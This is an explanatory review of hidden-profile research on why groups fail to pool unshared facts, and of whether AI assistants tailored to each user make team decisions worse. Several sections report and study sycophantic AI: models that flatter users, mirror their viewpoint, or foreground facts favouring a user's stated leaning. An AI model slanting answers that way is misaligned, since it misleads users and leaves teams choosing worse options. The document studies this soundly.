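# Do AI assistants tailored to each user worsen information pooling in team decisions?

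## What is a hidden profile, and why do groups fail to solve it?

A hidden profile is a group decision task in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each of them holds alone. Each member's own facts favour some other option, so a group that adds up its members' opinions chooses badly. Social psychologists have studied such tasks since the 1980s, mostly with small groups of students choosing between invented candidates for a job. The groups usually fail. They talk mainly about what everyone already knew and settle on an option that had support when the discussion began.

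A user-tailored assistant is an AI assistant whose answers adapt to one user's stated views, history, profile or way of framing a question. Each member of a team may consult a different one, which adds a new influence on what members think before a meeting. Whether this makes teams worse at pooling information depends a good deal on why they fail to pool it without AI, so the experiments on human groups come first.

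Suppose three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cleo, must choose between two suppliers, X and Y. All three know the same four merits of Y. Each also knows two merits of X that the other two don't.

| | Merits of Y known | Merits of X known | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | y1, y2, y3, y4 | x1, x2 | Y leads 4 to 2 |
| Ben | y1, y2, y3, y4 | x3, x4 | Y leads 4 to 2 |
| Cleo | y1, y2, y3, y4 | x5, x6 | Y leads 4 to 2 |
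| All three together | y1 to y4 | x1 to x6 | X leads 6 to 4 |

Suppose every merit counts equally. Ana, Ben and Cleo each prefer Y, and each is right to, given what they individually know. But together they know more good things about X than about Y.

The four merits of Y are shared information because every member knows them before the discussion. The six merits of X are unshared information because each is known to only one member. A member's initial preference is the option they favour before anyone speaks. Information pooling means that members state their unshared facts and the group uses them in its decision.

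In a vote, Y would win three to nil. Discussion could lead the group to choose X instead, but only if members share merits of X that the others don't know. Ana already knows everything good about Y, so hearing it again should not change her mind. For X to overtake Y in her count, she has to hear at least three of the four merits of X that Ben and Cleo hold, because two would only produce a tie.

### The first experiment

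Stasser and Titus (1985) put real groups in this position in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. University students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate's full description had sixteen items. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. A was therefore the best candidate for anyone who had all the information.

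In some groups, every member received all the information. In others, Stasser and Titus distributed it unevenly. Each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. A third set of groups received a variant that pushed two members towards B and the other two towards C. In every group, the four members together held all the items. Stasser and Titus also warned everyone that the descriptions might be incomplete and that colleagues might know other things.

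Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose information was unevenly distributed. In the groups steered towards B, discussion increased support for the wrong candidate, with 61% of members preferring B before the meeting and 75% after it. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had the most supporters at the start or was one of two candidates tied for the most. The seven groups that chose A despite the uneven distribution each had at least two members who had favoured A from the beginning.

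Stasser and Titus did not record the discussions, but they asked members to write down everything they could remember about the candidates before and after the meeting. In the groups where information was unevenly distributed, members remembered more of the winning candidate's good points after the meeting than before. Most of these were points that every member had already read. Members did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from one another. Memory is an indirect measure of conversation, but Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, when they filmed three-person groups choosing a pilot for an airline. The groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones, and once a fact had been mentioned, they repeated it more often if it was shared.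 Psychologists call this tendency the shared-information bias.

### The arithmetic of who mentions what

Part of the explanation needs hardly any psychology. People never mention everything they know, and a fact that three people know has three chances to come up. Stasser and Titus made the point in words, and Stasser's later work turned it into a formula. If *n* members know a fact, and each of them mentions it with probability *p* regardless of what the others do, then the chance that all of them stay silent about it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the fact comes up is therefore

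1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of three members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know (*p* = 0.3), a fact that all three know has about a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows.

With those numbers, the discussion will contain on average 2.6 of Y's four merits and 1.8 of X's six, so the group hears more praise of Y even though X has more merits. Ana's chance of hearing at least three of the four merits she is missing is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or about 8%. The discussion contains more merits of X than of Y, on average, only if *p* rises above roughly 0.63, and even then Ana hears the three she needs only about half the time.

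The formula simplifies by assuming that members speak independently and that all facts are equally easy to bring up. In the filmed groups, members mentioned 55% of the unshared facts. From that rate, the formula predicts that they would mention about 91% of the shared facts, but they mentioned 79%. Shared facts still came up more often than unshared ones, though by less than the formula predicts.

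Shared facts tend to come up early in a discussion, so the facts still unsaid later on are increasingly unshared ones. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) reviews work by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys that extends Stasser's model in this way, and notes some experimental support for it. In principle, then, a group that keeps talking should eventually get to the merits of X, but groups often stop well before that.

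### Settling opinions before trading facts

Groups stop discussing partly because they treat the meeting as a negotiation. Members say which option they prefer, find out what the majority wants, and end the discussion. In one group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed, the members stated their preferences, saw that they all favored the same candidate, and chose that person without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

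Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups make a series of similar decisions, on average 36 in 56 minutes, and concluded that members combined their opinions and "paid little attention to anything else". That pace would encourage haste, and Brodbeck and colleagues cite the study partly to show that crowded agendas favour bargaining. An experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) isolates the cause better by comparing face-to-face groups under two instructions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that groups that had to exchange facts before preferences solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that exchanged preferences first.

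The same researchers found a similar effect without live discussion. They told only some participants what their (fictitious) colleagues preferred. Of those who weren't told, 61% found the best option, compared with 28% of those who were. Knowing the colleagues' preferences did harm even when one of them was correct. So early talk of preferences seems to change how people use the facts, in addition to taking up meeting time.

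### Judging facts by whether they fit

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested individuals instead of groups. Each participant read incomplete information about some job candidates, stated a preference, and then read the written record of a discussion that covered every available fact and reached no decision. Most participants whose initial information had been misleading still missed the best candidate, even though they had seen all the facts and had no group vote to win.

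Participants rated information that agreed with their initial preference as better than information that contradicted it, and this difference in ratings statistically accounted for their sticking with their first choice. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or stubborn. People readily accept a fact that fits what they already believe, but they look more closely at one that doesn't, and a closer look at almost any fact turns up some weakness.

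One could still object that the written record kept some features of group discussion. For instance, it showed colleagues confirming the shared facts, and it was wordy, like conversation. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) raised both objections in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* and ran two experiments to address them.

In one experiment, some participants received initial information sheets that favoured candidate C. The facts that their fictitious colleagues confirmed favoured B, and the complete file favoured A. If confirmation by others determined their choice, these participants should have switched to B, but 58% stayed with C.

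The other experiment replaced the written discussion with bulleted lists. Participants read one list, stated a preference, then received the lists of two supposed colleagues and made a final choice with all three lists in front of them. A quarter chose correctly. Among participants who got the same three lists all at once and stated no preference beforehand, 78% chose correctly, close to the 87% among people who read one complete list. Real three-person groups, whose members each received one of the three lists and then talked, chose correctly in one of 15 attempts.

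The samples were small, with 15 to 18 people in each individual condition. The comparison is also imperfect because the first list was labeled "your information" in one condition and with a colleague's name in the other, and people tend to trust facts they think of as their own. Even so, the gap between 25% and 78% is large given that people in both conditions read the same facts.

Faulmüller and colleagues then asked how well a group would do if it exchanged every fact and suffered only from this individual bias. If each of three members has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. An ideal group, which adopts the right answer as soon as anyone proposes it, would succeed at that rate. A group that decides by majority needs two members to see the answer, and would succeed about 16% of the time. Groups with this bias would therefore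 often fail even if they shared every fact. Ben and Cleo could tell Ana all four merits of X that they know, and she might still find each a little less convincing than the merits of Y.

### Facts that nobody can vouch for

Unshared facts are also at a disadvantage because other group members can't confirm them. When Ana mentions y2, Ben and Cleo can confirm it because they have read it too, but when Ben mentions x3, nobody else can. Mojzisch and colleagues (2005), whose experiment Brodbeck and colleagues describe, found that people judged an item more favourably when other group members could corroborate it. This held whether or not the person judging the item already knew it, so a preference for one's own information can't fully explain the effect. Brodbeck and colleagues treat that preference as a separate bias.

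In a hidden profile, shared information often also fits members' preferences, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, separated them and found that fit with a preference affected how people evaluated information whether or not it was shared. Participants also preferred to discuss and ask for information that agreed with what they already thought. What members ask for matters as much as what they contribute, because a member who requests only agreeable information will not draw out the rest.

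Repetition may also give shared facts more influence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people not taking into account that they have heard an argument before. Faulmüller and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to doubt that this matters much by itself. The shared facts appeared on all three lists, and people without a prior preference coped with the repetition quite well. But repetition by a colleague in conversation may well carry more weight than repetition on paper.

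Recognized expertise can partly substitute for confirmation. If Cleo is the team's acknowledged expert on delivery times, a fact about delivery times is more credible coming from her. Brodbeck and colleagues review experiments by Stasser and others in which members knew who was expert in what. Those groups discussed more unshared information, and in one study they also solved the hidden profile more often.

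### How the causes work together

Brodbeck and colleagues combine these findings in their information asymmetries model. They first distinguish groups by how the facts are distributed. A group has a manifest profile if each member's facts favour the same option as the complete set does, and a hidden profile if they favour a different one. They then sort the known biases in how groups handle facts into three kinds: bargaining over preferences, favouring some facts in the discussion, and favouring some facts in private judgement.

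How much harm these biases do depends heavily on which option the unshared facts support. If the six unshared facts had been further merits of Y, Ana, Ben and Cleo could have voted after thirty seconds and been right, though they would have learned less from one another than they might have. With the actual facts, every bias pushes them towards Y, the wrong choice. On this account, a group can beat both a lone decision-maker and a simple vote only when the facts each member holds would mislead them on their own and the group handles all the facts even-handedly.

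The biases also reinforce one another. A group that bargains finishes early, before the part of the discussion in which unshared facts are most likely to surface. A member who finds a fact unconvincing is less likely to mention it, so a private judgement made before the meeting affects what the others hear.

Stasser's formula used a single *p* for every fact, but in a hidden profile the unshared facts are the ones that contradict their owner's preference. Ana, for example, favours Y, but her unshared facts, x1 and x2, count against it. If, for illustration, members mention a fact that supports their preference with probability 0.4 and one that contradicts it with probability 0.2, each merit of Y comes up 78% of the time and each merit of X 20%. That is a much wider gap than the 66% and 30% with a single *p*.

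The model synthesizes earlier work, and Brodbeck and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not yet tested all of its links, including whether bargaining and the biased judging of facts strengthen each other. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt later studied a related question in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*. They found that people in the majority judged unshared facts with more bias than people in the minority did. Knowing that one's colleagues agree apparently makes it easier to dismiss a new fact.

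### How much pooling matters

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analysed 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of their discussion on shared facts, as Stasser's formula would predict. In a group of six, with *p* still at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time, while an unshared fact comes up no more often than before.

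In the same meta-analysis, Nicholson and colleagues also found that the proportion of unshared facts a group brought out correlated with the quality of its decision at *r* = .56, a large effect by the standards of social psychology. How much the discussion focused on unshared facts correlated more weakly with decision quality, at *r* = .25.

The difference between those figures matters because a group can spend most of its meeting on one unshared fact and still miss the other five. Groups that bring out more of the unshared facts tend to make better decisions, whatever else they discuss. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a similar result from an experiment in which three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared than unshared facts, as usual, but only the amount of unshared information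 they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

These are correlations, however, and part of the .56 may arise because a group with a member who leans towards the right answer will both mention more facts that support it and be more likely to choose it. A correlation of .56 also leaves about two-thirds of the variation between groups unexplained, so it is compatible with Faulmüller and colleagues' finding that people can have all the facts and still choose wrongly.

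### When disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus had expected that groups split between B and C would argue more, examine the options more closely and discover A. But the split groups chose A 12% of the time and the united groups 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the idea again and found that disagreement did help groups discover the best option.

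Stasser and Titus had handed out facts meant to produce disagreement, but the facts did not reliably do so. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people which candidate they preferred and built the groups from their answers. The groups chose among four candidates for a pilot's job. C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member's sheet made C look weaker than the rest. With four candidates, three members could each prefer a different wrong one, so the study could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right.

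When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose C. This rose to 26% when members disagreed but none preferred C, and to 62% when one member favoured C from the start. It made no difference whether one member dissented from the other two or all three preferred different candidates. All 19 groups whose members had the full information chose C.

In the films, groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes and brought out 71% of the facts, while groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes and brought out 54%. Groups with dissent also favored shared facts slightly less, but in the statistical analysis most of the benefit came from the amount of discussion. Groups that discussed more said more about C, which gave them a better chance of noticing that C was the best. People who disagree cannot close the meeting after a minute, so they have more time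 to bring up unshared facts.

The groups were not assembled entirely at random, because the experimenters could not dictate whom each member would prefer. The 62% also gives limited grounds for optimism, because it depends on a member who favoured C despite seeing the same kind of misleading sheet as everyone else. Ana, Ben and Cleo have no such member. Their case also rules out useful disagreement among people who are all wrong, because there are only two options and anyone who disagreed with them would have to favour X.

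Assigned disagreement seems to help groups less reliably than real disagreement. In an experiment by Greitemeyer and others (2006), which Nicholson and colleagues summarise, each member had to argue for an assigned candidate. The groups discussed more unshared facts but made no better decisions. A devil's advocate did improve decisions in a study by Waddell and others (2013), but also increased personal friction in the group.

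### Are hidden profiles too artificial to matter?

These findings may not hold outside the laboratory. Experimenters choose the facts and distribute them so that every member is misled. The participants are mostly students who have never met, and they often have to memorise a sheet of facts and hand it back before they talk. As Stasser and Titus point out, "best" here means the option that most of the group's information supports, and real decisions may have no agreed way of counting that information. In ordinary working life, people's separate facts may usually lead to the same conclusion, in which case a quick vote does no harm.

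Experiments on strangers may overstate how badly an established team would do. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the culprit in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two acquaintances did best when each member held clues that the others lacked. This was because groups with acquaintances pooled what they knew, while strangers tended to add up their opinions.

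Other parts of the objection are weaker. Brodbeck and colleagues found that unaided groups usually succeed between 0% and 30% of the time, across tasks in business, hiring, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, with both students and experienced practitioners. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) reports a hidden-profile experiment with board members. Researchers have also begun to use hidden-profile tasks to study groups with an AI facilitator, as in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025).

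Brodbeck and colleagues answer the objection that hidden profiles are rare by arguing that these are the only situations in which a meeting can improve a decision. Meetings take time, and organisations justify them partly by saying that several people know more than one. But when each person's own facts already favour the best option, combining what they know doesn't improve the choice. Such a meeting may still be worth holding, because people accept decisions they took part in.

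A hidden profile looks the same to the team as a manifest one. Ana, Ben and Cleo feel reassured when they find that they all favour Y for the same four reasons, but they would feel the same if Y really were the better supplier. So even a team that rarely faces a hidden profile cannot tell when it has one without asking what each member knows that the others do not. How often real teams face hidden profiles remains an open question, and experiments that create them by design cannot answer it.

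### Three things that "tailored" can mean

Now suppose Ana discusses the choice with an AI assistant the evening before the meeting. The assistant might be "tailored" in three separate ways.

The assistant may fit its answer to her. If she has said that she leans towards Y, it may dwell on Y's strengths, and it would have written something different for a colleague who supplied the same files but leaned towards X. One can check for this by keeping the facts fixed, changing the user or the user's stated opinion, and seeing whether the answer changes.

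An assistant may be private, meaning that only one member sees its exchanges, whether or not it adapts anything to her. If a message from Ana's private assistant shows her that x1 is a stronger point than she had realised, Ben and Cleo will learn this only if she tells them. All the members see a shared assistant's messages, so Ben and Cleo could have read it there themselves.

Ana's assistant may have read only her notes, which list four merits of Y and two of X. If so, it will recommend Y even if it is accurate, careful and free of flattery, because Y is ahead on those facts. The same is true of Ben's and Cleo's assistants.

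Actual products combine these properties in different ways. A general chatbot with its memory off, which each colleague uses separately with their own notes, is private and has limited knowledge, but it holds no profile of anyone. An assistant that can read the whole team's files and adjusts its emphasis to each reader is fitted and private, but it can see x1 to x6. An assistant that answers in the team's shared chat has no private channel, but it may still agree with whoever asked the question. An experiment that compares a flattering assistant with a neutral one, when both see only the user's own facts, measures the effect of fitted content. It doesn't show what would happen if either assistant had also read Ben's notes.

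## How could assistants tailored to each member make pooling better or worse?

Ana's conversation with her assistant before the meeting may change which facts she is likely to mention and how much weight she gives to what Ben and Cleo tell her. Researchers have argued that each of these changes could harm or improve pooling, mostly in hypotheses and design proposals.

Anita Woolley, who studies collective intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Generative AI and collaboration* (2025) that AI may fragment work and isolate people if an organisation uses it as an "individual production technology", which helps each person do their own work. It could instead improve a group's memory, attention and reasoning if used as a "coordination technology". DeJeu and Woolley (2025), in *Woolley and Team Explore AI's Potential for Enhancing Teams' Collective Intelligence*, define memory as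 members' grasp of who knows what, attention as their grasp of who is dealing with what, and reasoning as their agreement on goals. A hidden profile is largely a problem of memory, because Ana has little reason to mention x1 unless she realises that Ben and Cleo lack it. Woolley counts "personalized knowledge assistance" among the helpful uses, so she does not treat tailoring as harmful in itself.

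Jason Burton and 27 co-authors also describe both benefits and risks in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (2024). According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, they expect translation and writing help to let more people join discussions, and they think AI could summarise opinions and find consensus. They also warn that models may leave out minority views and so create a false sense of agreement. An untailored assistant would pose the same risk, because it comes from what the models learned in training. Finding consensus would not help Ana, Ben and Cleo, because they already agree on the wrong supplier.

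### How tailored assistants could harm pooling

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalised models, acknowledges that a system that learns a user's preferred perspectives may keep supplying material that confirms them. If everyone used a differently personalised system, people might also lose some of the common knowledge they rely on to deliberate together. The paper proposes limiting personalisation and requiring some diversity in what users see.

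Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, state the argument about selection mathematically. In their model, a user has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* the probability Pr(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h**, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h** and replies with examples drawn from the world as it is. With enough examples, a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule will settle on the true hypothesis, provided it was among those she considered.

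A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from Pr(*d* | *h**) instead, which means that it supplies what one would expect to see if *h** were true. The user takes the new example, *d*₁, for independent evidence and updates as before:

Pr(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ Pr(*d*₁ | *h*) × Pr(*h* | *d*₀).

The update is circular, because the chatbot chose *d*₁ to suit *h**. Batista and Griffiths show that if users pick hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, their average belief stays at Pr(*h* | *d*₀), so as a population they learn nothing. But each user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis grows surer of it. This happens even if she is neither vain nor stubborn, because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot gave her a fair sample.

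The supplier example fits this model imperfectly. Hearing y1 again should teach Ana nothing, so the argument applies to her only if she mistakes a new elaboration of y1 for a separate point, or if the assistant adds outside material that favours Y. Even if her beliefs don't change, an answer with five paragraphs on Y and one line on X may leave x1 and x2 less fresh in her mind the next morning, and she may forget to bring them up.

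Batista and Griffiths model one person and one chatbot. Research on human groups suggests how a more certain user could make a meeting worse, because it found that members often bargain over preferences and stop before they have shared many facts. If Ana arrives certain of Y, she has more reason to open with her verdict and less reason to ask Ben what he knows. If Ben and Cleo are just as certain, all three may feel that their assistants have checked the choice independently, even though assistants that only repeat their users' opinions add no new information.

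Confidence could also help if members started out favouring different options. Confident people give way less easily, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups with dissent talked longer and brought up more facts. So the harm from confidence should be greatest in teams like Ana's, where all the members favour the same wrong option.

Another worry is that tailored assistants could erode the shared meaning of words. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a near future in which AI generates everything a person reads or watches for that person alone. Colleagues' messages pass through the sender's assistant and then the recipient's, which rewords them in the style the recipient prefers. People still use the same words, but they attach them to experiences that nobody else has had. An AI translator can keep the conversation going, but Sarkar fears it will also hide how little the speakers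 share.

That case is deliberately extreme. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a more ordinary one, in which people rely on language models to interpret a loosely defined term and a group ends up with several firm but different readings of it. Suppose Cleo shares her x5 by telling the meeting that X is "more flexible", meaning that X will change an order at short notice. Ana's assistant has been using "flexible" for payment terms, and Ana knows that Y's terms are generous too, so she hears no advantage for X and misses Cleo's unshared fact even though Cleo has mentioned it.

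People usually catch misunderstandings by asking what the other person means. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shaikh and others in which language models produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people did, and seemed to respond as if common ground already existed. Lindley and colleagues argue more generally that giving collaborators access to the same information does not give them the same understanding of it.

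Private AI sessions may also draw attention away from colleagues. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) suggest that people working to a deadline turn to their own AI sessions, whose context teammates cannot see, and that somebody then has to combine the results by personal judgement. This is a hypothesis prompted by a short pilot study, and they predict that teams under time pressure will talk to one another less with AI than without it. In McCombs School of Business' *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Ed Anderson, a professor there, similarly says that AI can raise individual productivity while weakening a team's knowledge, trust and coordination.

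Pooling would suffer because members would have fewer occasions to speak. Ana now takes a question she would once have asked Ben to an assistant that has never seen x3, so Ben has no cue to mention it. Unshared facts are also the most likely to be missed when discussions are shorter, because they tend to come up late. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that people might come to prefer the private session because an assistant that offers understanding without effort raises the standard by which they judge other people. That study was about personal dilemmas and close relationships, so applying it to colleagues is a guess.

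### How they could help

An assistant could improve pooling most directly by identifying the information unique to each teammate and encouraging that person to share it, as *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) proposes. Participants in a hidden-profile task do not know which of their facts the others have, so the assistant would supply this missing part of group memory.

If Ana's private assistant has read only her notes, it, like Ana, can't tell that four of the six merits in them are common knowledge. Access to Ben's and Cleo's notes would solve this, and a cruder rule might too. In a hidden profile, the facts that count against a member's preference are typically known only to that member. The assistant could therefore ask Ana which facts in her notes count against Y, and prompt her to mention those. It would identify x1 and x2 without seeing anyone else's notes. This is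 still tailoring, since the prompt depends on what Ana prefers, but it is the opposite of sycophancy. Sarkar similarly notes that personalisation could present people with conflicting evidence and target their particular blind spots.

A member may also know that a fact is new to the others and keep quiet about it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, note that junior people often agree in public with seniors they think are wrong. They built a system that lets a junior member send an objection privately, rewords it, and posts it to the group as the AI's own. The system also posts counterarguments it generates itself, so the seniors cannot tell which messages began with a person. Lee and colleagues expected junior members to feel safer, but in their experiment these members took part more and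 felt less safe. Getting a fact into the discussion and making its owner comfortable may therefore need different designs.

Other proposals address the number of facts people have to remember. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* that people struggle to keep track of many attributes of several options at once, and that a running summary of the discussion can make this easier. If Ana no longer has to remember ten merits, she can think more about what they add up to, and she will more easily notice that x4 has come up and x3 has not.

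But summaries can also lose facts. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) points out that people who receive a ready-made synthesis may not see how the AI chose its sources, how it weighed conflicting readings or what it left out. A summary that fits Ana's leaning might drop x1 as a minor detail, and Ben and Cleo would have no way of noticing. Sankaran and Banerjee add that AI can produce material faster than a team can evaluate it, so an assistant could reduce each member's overload and still leave the team with more to read.

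An assistant might also help Ana understand what her colleagues say. Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues (2026), in *Aïra*, complain that developers build research assistants for individuals, and describe one for teams from several disciplines. It uses the record of a meeting to set out each discipline's perspective, a glossary of terms the disciplines use differently, the assumptions behind decisions, and any remaining disagreements. It could have caught the two meanings of "flexible". Because it works from what people said, it cannot recover a fact that nobody mentioned. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), participants who tried a system with private prompts and group summaries said it helped them explain their reasoning and look at the problem as another discipline would. The study did not test whether their teams performed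 better.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private assistant might weaken the bias towards agreeable facts by repeating a colleague's point that goes against the user's first preference. The repetition could give the point some of the confirmation that unshared facts usually lack. For example, after Ben mentions x3, Ana's assistant could bring it up again and explain why it matters for the deliveries she is responsible for. Córdova and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for one of their results and did not test it separately. Sarkar's objection also applies here, because a point that an assistant has reworded to suit Ana may no longer be quite the point Ben made.

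### The supplier choice with different numbers

The supplier example can illustrate some of these effects. After the discussion, Ana still counts four merits for Y. For X, she counts her own two, plus any of the other four that Ben and Cleo mention. If they mention each one with probability *p*, her average count for X is 2 + 4*p*, which equals her count for Y when *p* = 0.5.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 without AI, 0.2 if the assistants favour each user's leaning, and 0.6 if they prompt members for unshared facts. The last three columns give the chance of each outcome in Ana's own count, rounded to the nearest percent.

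| | *p* | Average count for X | X ahead | Tie | Y ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants favour each user's leaning | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3% | 15% | 82% |
| No assistants | 0.3 | 3.2 | 8% | 26% | 65% |
| Turning point | 0.5 | 4.0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Assistants prompt for unshared facts | 0.6 | 4.4 | 48% | 35% | 18% |

On average, X wins only with the prompting assistants, but results vary widely between meetings because there are so few facts. Even at *p* = 0.6, Ana finishes with X ahead in slightly less than half of all meetings. The slanting assistants do little damage here because a team that starts at 0.3 was already very likely to choose Y. The same loss of 0.1 would matter more to a team that started near the turning point.

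The values of *p* are illustrative. The 0.3 has some support from Córdova and colleagues' experiment, which also gave each member four shared and two unshared facts about each option. Groups without AI mentioned on average 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, or 28%. Their members were strangers typing in a chat window. The face-to-face groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed mentioned about twice that share. The 0.2 and the 0.6 are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if assistants lower or raise *p*.

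The sum also assumes that Ana gives full credit to every merit she hears. Most of Faulmüller and colleagues' participants who had first stated a preference chose wrongly even with every fact in front of them, the equivalent of *p* = 1. Suppose Ana gives a merit she hears from a colleague only a fraction *w* of the weight she gives her own. Her average count for X becomes 2 + 4*pw*, so X is ahead only if *pw* exceeds 0.5. With *w* = 0.8, the count with prompting assistants falls from 4.4 to 3.92, and Y is narrowly ahead again. If *w* is below 0.5, Y stays ahead even when Ben and Cleo mention everything they know.

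An assistant that made Ana more confident in Y would lower *w*, and one that explained Ben's points in her terms might raise it. The same assistant could raise *p* and lower *w*, for instance by prompting Ana to speak up while flattering her judgement. An experiment that counted only the facts members mentioned would then show an improvement, although the team might choose no better than before.

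Most of the arguments that tailoring does harm depend on several things all being true. A slanted answer does little harm if the user sees through it, or if it changes the user's mind but the team still compares its facts. The argument about attention is an exception, since a private session could replace a talk with Ben even if every answer in it were neutral. Experiments therefore need to test whether tailoring slants what an assistant tells its user, whether slanted answers change what the user thinks, and whether any of this changes what teams share and decide.

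## Does tailoring change what an assistant tells its user?

Tailoring usually changes the answer. Most models that researchers have tested agree with users more and mention fewer alternatives when they have information about the user. The effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the model, the information and how the model receives it.

### How an assistant gets to know its user

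A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations. Any information it uses about Ana has to be in its context window, the text it is given before it generates an answer. The simplest way to provide this information is to include her earlier messages and the replies in full.

Products that remember users across chats usually shorten past conversations before using them. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: the system extracts short notes from past conversations, retrieves notes for the new question and places them in the context window. A memory profile condenses such notes into a description of the user. In the paper's tests on moral questions, a commercial system called Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens (words or parts of words).

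Users can also state their preferences outright, but an assistant may be able to infer them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that personal AI agents could infer a user's wealth from a single email. When the researchers removed income from the profile, the agents inferred it from related details such as employment or postcode. An assistant with access to Ana's email might similarly work out that she leans towards Y.

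The wording of the question matters too. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, kept each question and its facts the same and added only a remark that leaned towards one answer or away from it. Some remarks were tentative ("I think maybe") and others firm ("I'm certain"). They scored six models with the formula

*S* = log₁₀ [(*P*₊ + *τ*) / (*P*₋ + *τ*)].

Here *P*₊ is how often the model gives a particular answer after a remark in its favour, *P*₋ is how often it gives that answer after a remark against it, and *τ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the remark makes no difference. A score of 0.3 means the model gives the answer about twice as often after a remark in its favour as after a remark against it.

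One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Average scores on these questions ranged from 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 (about 3.3) for Mistral Large 3. Firmer remarks generally had more effect. So Ana can influence a reply just by saying she is certain about Y, even without any memory feature.

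### Agreeing with users and taking their point of view

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery, and perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. An assistant can mirror a viewpoint without endorsing anything.

If Ana says she leans towards Y and her assistant calls Y an excellent choice, she can recognise the compliment and discount it. But if Y's merits are mostly financial and Ana has often asked about costs, the assistant might organise the whole comparison around costs and put x1 and x2 in a last line under "other considerations". Every sentence would be true, and Ana would never see the version it would have written for a colleague with other interests. This second kind of tailoring matters more for pooling because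 it is harder to notice and because the facts it plays down may be the ones her team lacks.

To measure both kinds, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever text questions they would normally ask an AI. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, and the students sent it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas and compared the models' answers with and without material from each student's conversations.

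The ten dilemmas came from the same Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every one. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample of 300.

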